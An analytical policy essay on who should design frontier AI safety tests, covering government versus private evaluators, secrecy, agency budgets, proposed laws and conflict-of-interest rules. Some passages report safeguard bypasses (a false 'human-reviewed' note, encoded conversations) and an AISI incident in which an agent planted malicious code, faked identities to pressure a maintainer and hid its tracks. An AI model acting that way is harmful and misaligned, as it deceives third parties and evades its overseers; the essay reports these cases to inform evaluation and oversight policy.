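De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests that if the reviewing agency fails to report on its work, it should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within. An inspector general with the right clearance and suitable experts could examine tests that are kept secret from the public.

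The benchmark therefore belongs to a public body but so far has weak public accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* points out that both the testing and the choice of trusted partners are internal agency processes. In December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

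### Why accountability differs from having no stake

A government has its own interests in how AI models perform. It may want its country's companies to win, need their products for its armed forces, or fear blame for delaying a popular product. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones as the United States fights to keep its lead. Such comparisons can be accurate and useful, but an agency praised for them has a reason to choose tests on which American models do well.

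Political pressure can also affect a body backed by many governments. Jackson and colleagues describe how governments that preferred cautious estimates pressured the UN's climate panel, which works by consensus. They expect an equivalent panel for AI to face similar pressure. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Trump administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI.

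A government's interests overlap with the public's more than a company's do. If someone used an AI model to engineer a deadly virus, voters would be among the dead, so an elected government has a reason to consider much of the harm that a company can ignore. But it has less reason to consider deaths abroad, and a rare disaster may happen long after the responsible officials have left. A government could also make its tests too strict, because voters are more likely to blame an official for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one.

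The advantage of having a government design evaluations is that outsiders have ways to discover and correct its bias. An evaluator funded by charities may have less at stake in the results, but citizens can't vote out its board or demand its records under freedom-of-information law. If a government removes those checks, the fourth premise depends only on officials' good intentions.

### Could a public body build a good test in time?

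Most American experts in AI security work outside government, and federal hiring and security clearance are too slow for a crisis, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. They have an interest in saying this about regulators, because their own method is meant to fill that gap, but the claim is consistent with the institute's account of where the experts work.

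A better test can do less good if it arrives late. Suppose that a government test would detect 80% of hazardous models and take a year to build, while a third party's test would detect 60% and take four months. If hazardous models appear at a steady rate and both tests keep working, the government's test will not have caught more of them in total until three years after work on both began, and many AI tests become too easy before then.

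A government could use the quick test while building the better one, or hire outside experts to speed up its own work. So the fifth premise is most doubtful when officials try to do everything themselves.

### How the memo sorts tests

Thurnherr and colleagues apply their argument to each test separately. They first ask who is capable of developing the test, and then which of the capable candidates is most suitable. To judge suitability, they consider who would be quickest, who is independent enough given the importance of the risk, and, if the designer's interests differ from the public's, whether a public body could detect a test that didn't work.

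The memo announces nine criteria for these decisions, but its body lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The last column of the table below shows where each criterion matters most.

| Criterion | What a government would ask | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | How rare is the necessary knowledge, such as virology? | Who is capable |
| Secrecy | Does the designer need classified information? | Who is capable |
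| Urgency | Could serious harm come soon, with no adequate test available? | Who is suitable |
| Incentives | Does the designer want to prevent this harm as much as the public does? | Who is suitable |
| Model access | Does the designer need more access than ordinary users have? | Who is capable |
| Cost | Who can pay for the data, experts and computing? | Who is capable |
| Expertise in the method | Does the work need special skill in prompting or in studying a model's internals? | Who is capable |
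| Verifiability | Could a public body check that the test works? | Who is suitable |

The memo's worked examples also cover how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the testing is. Both factors come from the earlier study of other industries by Stein and colleagues, and either might be the missing ninth criterion.

The criteria have no weights, so two officials could disagree about who should develop the same test. If a company could finish an urgent test in a month and a more independent agency would need a year, the urgency criterion would favour the company but the incentive criterion would favour the agency. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case, and they advise governments to keep reviewing the criteria as risks and methods change.

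### Three examples, and a selective conclusion

The memo applies the framework to three tests.

| Test | What it requires | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with nearly full access to its internals | Rare skills, extensive access and possibly classified data | AISI and other public bodies, in-house |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons using unclassified information, with an uplift study | Rare biological expertise, but no special access and few secrets | Several third parties with public funding, and possibly companies under a legal mandate |
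| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using only its questions and answers | Moderately rare skills, no special access and mostly unclassified information | Several third parties with public funding, and possibly companies under a legal mandate |

Only the first test goes to government designers, although all three concern large harms to outsiders. If incentives alone decided who should design a test, all three would be candidates for government design. The main difference is that the first needs secrets and extensive access, which few organisations outside government can get. The examples therefore support government design mainly because of what governments can do, and less because companies have conflicts of interest.

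Thurnherr and colleagues rate the uncertainty of the risk as medium for the advanced bioweapon test and high for the uplift study and the cyber test. They assign the uplift study and the cyber test to third parties, whereas in the study by Stein and colleagues, greater uncertainty went with more public involvement.

The memo therefore concludes that governments should write a few tests themselves, pay for many others and perhaps order companies to build some that officials can verify. In the longer term, Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to oversee a market of private test designers. They think some of the more direct support, such as taking on evaluators' legal liability, would be useful for two to four years but may not be sustainable after that.

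The American government has since taken a different approach to cyber tests with its classified, NSA-led benchmark. This may still be consistent with the framework, because a test that contains unknown flaws in real software is much more sensitive than ordinary hacking puzzles, and the memo's criteria would favour a government designer for it. The criteria would still favour third parties for tests that use only public information.

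### Which public role does the argument support?

A larger role for government can mean at least five things: setting requirements, writing the tests, commissioning them from others, running them or judging the results.

| Role | Example | How far the conflict-of-interest argument supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Connecticut sets risk standards for a pilot in which up to five private organisations assess AI systems | Strongly, because the choice of risks and pass marks decides what a test can find |
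| Writing tests | The classified hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409 | Mainly where poor tests are hard to detect and no independent designer is able to do the work |
| Commissioning tests | The publicly funded uplift studies in the memo | Strongly, if officials can recognise a bad test |
| Running tests | The CAISI evaluation before release that OpenAI has proposed | Indirectly, mostly where running a test involves redesigning it for each model |
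| Judging results | The NSA director's decision about which models are "covered" | Strongly, although this needs detailed knowledge of the test |

Setting requirements has the broadest support. Kalkar and colleagues, who describe the Connecticut pilot, also favour this role for lawmakers. This role lets elected officials decide which harms matter, which is a question of values as well as expertise. But it may not be enough, because a law that requires "a rigorous test for biological risk" leaves the designer to choose the tasks, the prompts and the comparison group.

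Commissioning evaluations lets a government influence those choices without employing every expert itself. But the officials who pay for a test, rather than the public, then have to detect whether it is poor. A department with no virologist could pay for a weak virology test and never find out. It needs enough skill to question a test's design, though less than it would need to produce the test.

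Some experts think a government should not write the tests even when they depend on secrets. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes that a small group with security clearance use intelligence to improve test design "without the government writing the tests". Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The three would pay for safety specifications only with money from outside the industry, and would keep that work separate from the evaluations and from shared testing tools, which companies could fund.

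Their arrangement might work when intelligence can be turned into harmless instructions, such as "include attackers who already have a trained chemist". It would work less well if the test had to contain the classified method, because whoever writes the test would need to see the method, whether or not they work for the government.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a company could launch its model if CAISI missed a deadline. It also suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors. But running tests is separate from developing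 them, and if CAISI ran a company's test without improving it, the result would keep all the weaknesses of the company's design.

The public may want government to have a smaller role than this argument implies. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts, even over direct government testing. This matters because the argument relies on public accountability, although a poll can't show who would design better tests. A government could respond by setting the requirements and paying independent experts to write the tests.

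No single body should do all five jobs without an outside check, because it would be reviewing its own work. Splitting the jobs reduces this risk, but whoever judges a score then has to learn how someone else built the test.

### Published tests and secret tests

If a government publishes its test questions, companies can train their models on the answers. A company could, for example, teach a model to refuse those exact questions while it still answers similar ones. Published questions can also end up in training data by accident, when companies collect text from the internet. But if the government keeps everything secret, nobody outside it can tell whether the test is good.

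Officials can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately whether to publish each part of the test. The questions and answers usually need to stay secret while the test is in use. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST already plans to grade models on exclusive data in its AI Technology Evaluation. Without giving away any answers, officials can often publish the list of harms a test covers, the type of attacker it assumes, the number of models tested and the decisions that followed.

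Encryption export controls provide a precedent. De Mooy notes that the United States published the key lengths at which its rules applied but classified its methods of assessment. For AI, she wants the government to publish the abilities that trigger a review, a maximum length for the review, the possible outcomes and a route of appeal. It would also publish yearly figures on models reviewed, the time taken and the results. Her proposal matters to companies too, because in the summer of 2026 an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, with no published criteria or defined route to reinstatement.

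Companies can work around a published threshold. De Mooy points out that if a review applies above a certain amount of training computation, a company can stay just below the limit and then improve its model with further training that uses little computing power. She would therefore use a computation threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

A government can share different details of the secret parts with different people. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving the company confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels set from the first day, because national-security secrecy tends to expand when its limits are undefined. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also favoured sharing general findings widely and restricting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies.

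An agency could help later reviewers by publishing old questions once it had replaced them, so that outside experts could judge their quality. Before testing a model, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An inspector could later use this code, which reveals nothing about the questions, to confirm that nobody had changed the test or its pass mark.

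These measures can't replace open criticism. A few reviewers with clearance will miss mistakes that hundreds of researchers might find, and they may share the agency's outlook. The case for secrecy is weakest when a test uses only public information and its designers can easily write new questions.

### One designer and one set of blind spots

If one agency writes all the tests for a risk, a single mistake, such as assuming that attackers work alone, can affect every model's results. Competing companies might make different mistakes, so some could notice a danger that others missed.

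A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons. Suppose each test misses a hazard 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, two tests will both miss it only 9% of the time. But if half of each test's misses come from an assumption that both designers share, both will miss it about 18% of the time. Even a hundred tests that share this assumption would all miss the hazard 15% of the time. More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, at least one of two independent tests will flag almost 10% of them.

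Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. People can be more confident in a result when the models agree, and can use any differences to find the assumptions that need more work. The same approach suits evaluations. A government could give two teams the same broad question, let each choose its own attackers, tasks and methods, and bring the teams together only after both had finished.

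Thurnherr and colleagues share the worry about relying on one body, warning that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding. They want many designers with different funding sources. They also caution that overconfident official guidance on what to test could discourage third parties from experimenting. Such guidance could narrow the range of tests even if the government wrote none of them.

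They also suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop and run the most critical tests for institutes elsewhere. This would save money and spare companies from giving sensitive access to a dozen governments, but it could make the problem worse. If the British institute overlooked a way to misuse a model, every country that relied on its test would overlook it too. Other governments could reduce that risk by sending their own experts to challenge the test's design before anyone used it.

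## Do government bodies have the skill, access and independence to do it?

Other countries are more likely to borrow tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) than from any other public body. AISI has skilled staff and early access to the leading companies' models, but no legal power to demand it. The European Union's AI Office has had strong legal powers since August 2026, but it hires outsiders for some of its technical work. CAISI, the American body, has agreements with the main developers, but its budget is small and the White House has reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

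### What AISI has built

Britain's AI minister, Narayan, says AISI has more than a hundred technical experts (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The government has announced a further £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Civil service pay is an obstacle because AI companies can offer senior researchers far more. The AI Security Institute partly closes the gap with a special allowance. *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from the institute, puts most offers to technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that scale, £74,605 is ordinary salary and £70,395 is the allowance. The institute also offers early access to several rival companies' models, which no single company can.

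AISI's best-known tool is Inspect, free software for writing and running AI tests. A designer supplies the tasks and a marking scheme. Inspect gives the model the tasks, along with tools if the test needs them, runs the exchange over many steps, and can use a second model to mark the answers. AISI writes its own tests in Inspect and lets anyone use the software. This makes it easier for another team to repeat a test, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

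UK AISI explained in 2024 that it often has little time with an unreleased model, so it sorts its tests by effort. Automated tests take a few days. If they find something worrying, staff spend a week or two writing prompts for that model and trying new attacks. Outside specialists spend several weeks on the most serious cases, and their work sometimes includes an uplift study. This system can miss a hazardous model if the automated tests don't flag it, because nobody then runs the deeper tests. In a hypothetical example, if the automated tests flag 60% of hazardous models and the deeper tests confirm 90% of those, the system catches only 54%. AISI called it an open question how well its quick tests predict the results of slower ones.

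The institute's staff also guard against overestimating a model's abilities by refining their prompts on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. Prompts tuned to the exact test questions can make a model look more capable than it is.

Some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) results would be less credible if they came from a company, because they compare rival companies' models. AISI found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before criminals can run it on their own machines. AISI has also published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

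### Flaws that government testers found

AISI and CAISI have both found weaknesses that a developer had missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how their testers attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests. The testers got past early versions of the filters entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. In another attack, they encoded harmful conversations so that the filters failed to detect them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because it decided that blocking this one method would not be enough. The testers also built a system that took a weak attack and improved it step by step until it worked on a wide range of requests.

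Anthropic was advertising its openness in this post, but a company has little to gain from inventing flaws in its product. The testers had unusually good access, including prototypes of the filters, versions of the model with and without safeguards, and lists of known weaknesses. They could also see the score the filter gave each attempt, so they knew whether a change of wording had helped even when the filter still blocked the request. Private testers with the same access might have found the same flaws. The case is good evidence that government testers can design attacks of this kind, but it doesn't show that they do it better than anyone else.

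According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses for hacking tests. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

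AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions by itself.

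Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins it began disclosing two days later, whereas the agent at AISI had tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic may have seen similar concealment in private, but AISI reported it publicly.

The incident also exposed poor test design at AISI. The test was about hacking, and AISI noticed the deception only because its staff were watching for odd network traffic. They had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but had no system for monitoring their behaviour during the test. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable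 for older models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

Private testers have made a similar mistake, so this one does not prove that governments are not competent to do such work. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a case at Irregular, a private firm that tests its models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Someone had mistakenly given the models internet access, and they broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test.

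### CAISI's small budget

American officials have much less money. CAISI gets $10 million of its parent agency's $1.85 billion in 2026 funding, or about 0.5 per cent, according to a letter from members of the House published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A loan from a government technology fund brings the total to roughly $15 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

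The think tank estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and tracking the field. The estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a test can go many years without a major update. Anthropic's best tests for automated research became too easy for its models much faster than that. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks that CAISI needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

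The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000 in Washington, and the think tank estimates that a technical employee on that salary costs around $350,000 in total. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or outside experts. CAISI's parent agency can pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary limit, and the think tank believes it will have to.

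CAISI has still produced useful work. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its best-known public reports cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

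### The AI Office's contractors

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The same year, the Commission invited bids for technical contracts worth about €9 million, divided by type of risk, to help it assess general-purpose models. METR, for example, has a contract to advise on methods for assessing loss of control.

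Adan and colleagues looked at who did what in three joint tests by the international network of AI institutes. They cite the AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests others had designed. Running other people's tests is a reasonable way to start, but officials who have never designed one may find it hard to recognise a bad test.

| Body | Known resources | Legal power over developers | Work on test design |
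|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical experts; £120m of new money | None | Inspect, hacking simulations, persuasion experiments, attacks on safeguards |
| CAISI | About $15m a year | None | Assessments of Chinese models, attacks on safeguards |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff of all kinds in 2025; about €9m in contracts | Can demand access, restrict sales and impose fines | Buys in expertise; has run other institutes' tests |

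### Governments that promote, fund and buy AI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose mission is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" (House Science Committee, 2026). All the leading American developers are part of the industry it is meant to promote, so an official who designs a very demanding test risks working against the agency's purpose, at least in the short run.

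Britain has a similar mixture of aims. In the 2025 release announcing AISI's new name, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". The October 2026 package that gave AISI £120 million also put £60 million into a state fund that buys stakes in British AI companies. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million.

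This conflict is probably weaker in Britain than in the United States. The most important models that AISI tests come from American companies, so a harsh report on one of them would not lower the value of the British fund. That would change if the fund bought a stake in a company whose models AISI tests. The American government has an interest in the success of nearly every company whose models CAISI might find dangerous.

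Britain's dependence on foreign companies could also compromise AISI's independence. The October package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, so the companies could contribute twice as much as the taxpayer. The laboratory is separate from AISI, whose staff don't need the credits to do their jobs. But the government that wants the companies' help with the laboratory also decides AISI's budget and remit. METR's free tokens raise the same concern on a much smaller scale.

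Governments are also customers of AI companies. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that in February 2025 Britain announced AISI's change of name and, on the same day, agreed to explore using Claude in public services. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory at a time when AI companies were moving into military work.

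Being a customer for AI models can improve a government's evaluations as well as bias them. A ministry that relies on a model has good reason to want a rigorous test of whether it leaks secrets, because a leak would harm the ministry itself. It has less reason to want a test that could delay a model it already plans to use. The risk of bias is therefore highest when a dangerous ability, such as hacking, threatens outsiders and the government wants that ability for itself.

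### Rivalry with other countries

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave CAISI its present name and directed it towards national security and foreign AI. The Institute for Progress includes tests for "CCP propaganda and backdoors" among the core work of even a poorly funded CAISI. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

The subject of a test for Chinese propaganda will usually make Chinese models look worse than American ones, however fairly CAISI runs the test. A company choosing a government's AI supplier might care just as much whether American models repeat claims that suit the US government, but CAISI has little reason to write that test.

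Outside scrutiny can partly remedy the problem in this case, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. Researchers anywhere can repeat CAISI's tests and object if the results are wrong, but they can't do this when CAISI tests an unreleased American model. Praise from Senator Budd's office gives CAISI a political reason to keep reporting on Chinese models, and those reports are also the easiest for outsiders to check.

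### When ministers change the subject

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. One of its teams studied AI's effects on society, including manipulation and poor advice. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start, but Meyer points out that the institute had invited applications for grants on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, warned that a range of harms might now go unaddressed.

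AISI has continued to study the danger of AI escaping human control, although Meyer also thought it no longer appeared to be doing so. In October 2025 a minister listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and AISI's 2026 incident report is largely about those risks. So the government dropped some harms from the institute's work and kept others. Meyer saw the decision as part of an effort to move closer to President Trump's policy, and no finding that biased AI had become harmless prompted it.

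In a democracy, ministers are entitled to decide which harms deserve public money. Voters who disagree can at least see what ministers decided, whereas a company can drop a test without telling anyone. But someone else then has to write tests for the harms that ministers leave out, and companies' own reporting on bias had also been declining.

Suppressing a result is worse than choosing a subject, because outsiders can't object to a result they never see. CAISI's silence may only be a pause while the government implements the president's June order on AI security, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The order also gives political appointees a say in which models it covers, because the director of the National Security Agency must consult the national cyber director and the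 White House science director, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

A commerce secretary can change CAISI's name and mandate without a vote in Congress. Obernolte has sponsored a bill to establish it in law. A statute could also require CAISI to publish its methods and results, except for dangerous details, so that officials could not withhold the rest unless Congress changed the law.

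AISI has more freedom to publish, as its account of its own mistakes shows. Its recent warnings are weaker evidence of independence. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. This view supported the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was calling for international action at the time. Publishing a finding that embarrassed him would be stronger evidence of AISI's independence.

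### Staff who come from the companies

Public bodies recruit from the same small pool of people as AI companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). He and the research director, Yarin Gal, have since left those posts, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

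As at private evaluators, these people bring useful knowledge, and the greater worry is that they may want to work for an AI company next. Civil service pay adds to the temptation, since a tester on £95,000 could earn several times as much at an AI company. British civil servants sometimes need permission to join a company they have dealt with, which gives some protection that many private evaluators lack. Long waiting periods before such moves would probably worsen AISI's recruitment problem, and higher pay might achieve more.

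Leung's two posts create a different kind of conflict. They give AISI's findings a quick route to policymakers, but they could also make it awkward for AISI to publish a result that undermines a policy its vice-chair helped to shape.

### Public and private evaluators depend on each other

After the July incident, AISI announced that it would work with METR on an independent review. METR is well qualified, but AISI is one of its funders and partners. Anthropic, whose model took most of the unsanctioned actions, gives METR free tokens and access to its systems, and plans to have METR review Anthropic's own incidents too. METR's report might displease a funder if it mainly blamed AISI's test design, or the company that gives it access if it mainly blamed the model.

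METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once and has many funders, so there is no particular reason to expect a lenient review. The problem is that everyone relies on so few organisations. If METR and AISI share a mistaken assumption about how to run hacking tests, neither may notice. AISI could reduce this risk by letting a second group with no ties to either body read the same records. A university security department might be suitable, since much of the question is about network controls and monitoring.

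The AI Office's contract with METR creates another overlap. If the Commission had to judge a test for loss of control, it might use methods that METR had advised on to assess a company that METR also works with. The Commission could ask someone else to check that part of the work. Government money makes METR less dependent on the companies, so ending these contracts to avoid the overlap could easily worsen the conflict of interest.

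### From goodwill to legal powers

AISI and CAISI have access to unreleased models because companies grant it voluntarily. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the June executive order did not change this for American agencies. According to the Institute for Progress, even the agency that protects America's critical infrastructure from hackers lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release in 2026.

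A government that depends on companies' goodwill has the same reason as METR to avoid offending them, but it is in a stronger position because it can threaten to pass a law. If a company shut AISI out after a critical report, ministers would have a strong argument for compulsory testing. The threat works only if companies believe it, and Britain has been slow to legislate. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. Narayan promised a year later to "legislate wherever necessary". In December 2026, the Business Quarter article *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported Burnham's view that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

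Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this when a company's documents don't show whether it is obeying the Act, or when the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

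These powers may not cover the most worrying period, because the Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers therefore argue the law does not cover incidents in which agents got out of test environments. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that millions of people use but not a more powerful one that a company uses only internally. The Commission may soon have to address this argument. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, possibly that month.

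Members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. None was law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
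| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would improve access the most, because its evaluators could watch a model during training without an invitation. But 18 months is a long time when companies release several generations of models a year. The MONITOR Act would give the regulator more leverage, because a company that withheld evidence could not launch its model. It would also pressure the regulator to approve models quickly, much as launch dates pressure a company's own testers.

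All three proposals would place the regulator in CAISI's department, which has a duty to promote American industry. The regulator would also need people who can design tests. If it blocked a model, it would have to defend the result behind its decision against a company that knew the model far better. The $27 million the administration has requested for CAISI would cover little more than basic evaluations, based on the Institute for Progress's figures.

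## Which rules for paying and choosing evaluators would reduce the conflicts?

Private evaluators will probably do much of the testing for years because government bodies are limited in what they can do. Lawmakers can still change what an evaluator gains or loses by being frank. An evaluator is better off being frank when qR > rF. In the invented example of a small evaluator, this required a chance of exposure above 12%.

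A rule can help by reducing the future business at stake (F) or the effect of an unfavorable report on that business (r), or by making a lax report more likely to be exposed (q) or its exposure more damaging to the evaluator (R). Several popular rules do nothing to improve the test itself, which is a separate problem.

### Recusal and bans on other business

The easiest rule to adopt bars people who own shares in a company from evaluating its models. Kalkar and colleagues want to extend it to anyone whose immediate family owns shares. The rule addresses an individual evaluator's stake but not their employer's. In such a small field, the family extension could also exclude the only specialist in a certain test because her spouse owns shares.

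Disclosure matters mostly because the other rules depend on it. Nobody can remove a shareholder from an evaluation without knowing about the shares. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Recusal would also be a poor remedy for those conflicts, because excluding everyone with strong views on AI risk would leave few evaluators.

They would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. Since 2002, American law has similarly banned financial auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit. In the invented example, an evaluator with a consulting practice would be frank only if the chance of exposure were at least 32%, and a ban would bring that threshold back down to 12%. The evaluator would still want its next evaluation contract, so the original conflict would remain.

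Such a ban needs careful wording. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic helps other firms adopt Claude, so a rule against selling advice to Anthropic might not cover it. A very broad rule would also do harm, because an evaluator that finds a flaw may know best how to fix it. A possible compromise is in California's new law on AI auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It requires the auditor's report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency, so the company gets this advice without a second contract.

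### Registering the test in advance

Kalkar and colleagues want every evaluator to record a plan before testing starts. The plan would state the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it could affect, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator could change the plan but would have to document and justify each change. The final report would have to separate the planned tests from anything else the evaluator tried.

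Requiring an evaluator to name its test in advance, or to report every version it runs, limits its freedom to pick a convenient result. Suppose a hazardous model faces three versions of a test, and each version has an independent 30% chance of missing the hazard. An evaluator that runs all three and reports only the most reassuring result will report no hazard about 66% of the time. If it has to name one version in advance, it will miss the hazard 30% of the time. If it has to report all three, the chance that none of them shows the hazard is about 3%.

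Registering a test plan helps only if someone with the right expertise reads it before testing begins and can send it back. Otherwise, an evaluator could register a weak plan, such as a test of fifty easy prompts, follow it exactly and report the result honestly.

A registered plan could make elicitation worse if evaluators followed it rigidly, since finding the best prompts takes trial and error. A better plan would set the pass mark and a minimum amount of effort but leave the prompts open. A registration rule should also allow justified changes, such as the one Hong and colleagues made to their pass mark before they knew who was in which group.

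### Checking the evaluator's work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that licenses evaluators should also review some of their evaluations: a random selection, those with especially serious consequences and any that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed its licence.

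Even occasional checks could give the evaluator a reason to be frank. If reviewers checked one evaluation in five and recognised a lax report 70% of the time, the chance of exposure in the example would rise from 10% to about 23%, well above the 12% at which the evaluator starts to do better by being frank. But if the reviewers only repeated the same weak prompts, they would expose nothing.

A check used in forensic science would suit test design better. Laboratories analyse samples for which the organiser already knows the correct answer, which shows how often the laboratories are right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest checking AI evaluators the same way and, where feasible, hiding the test cases in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are real.

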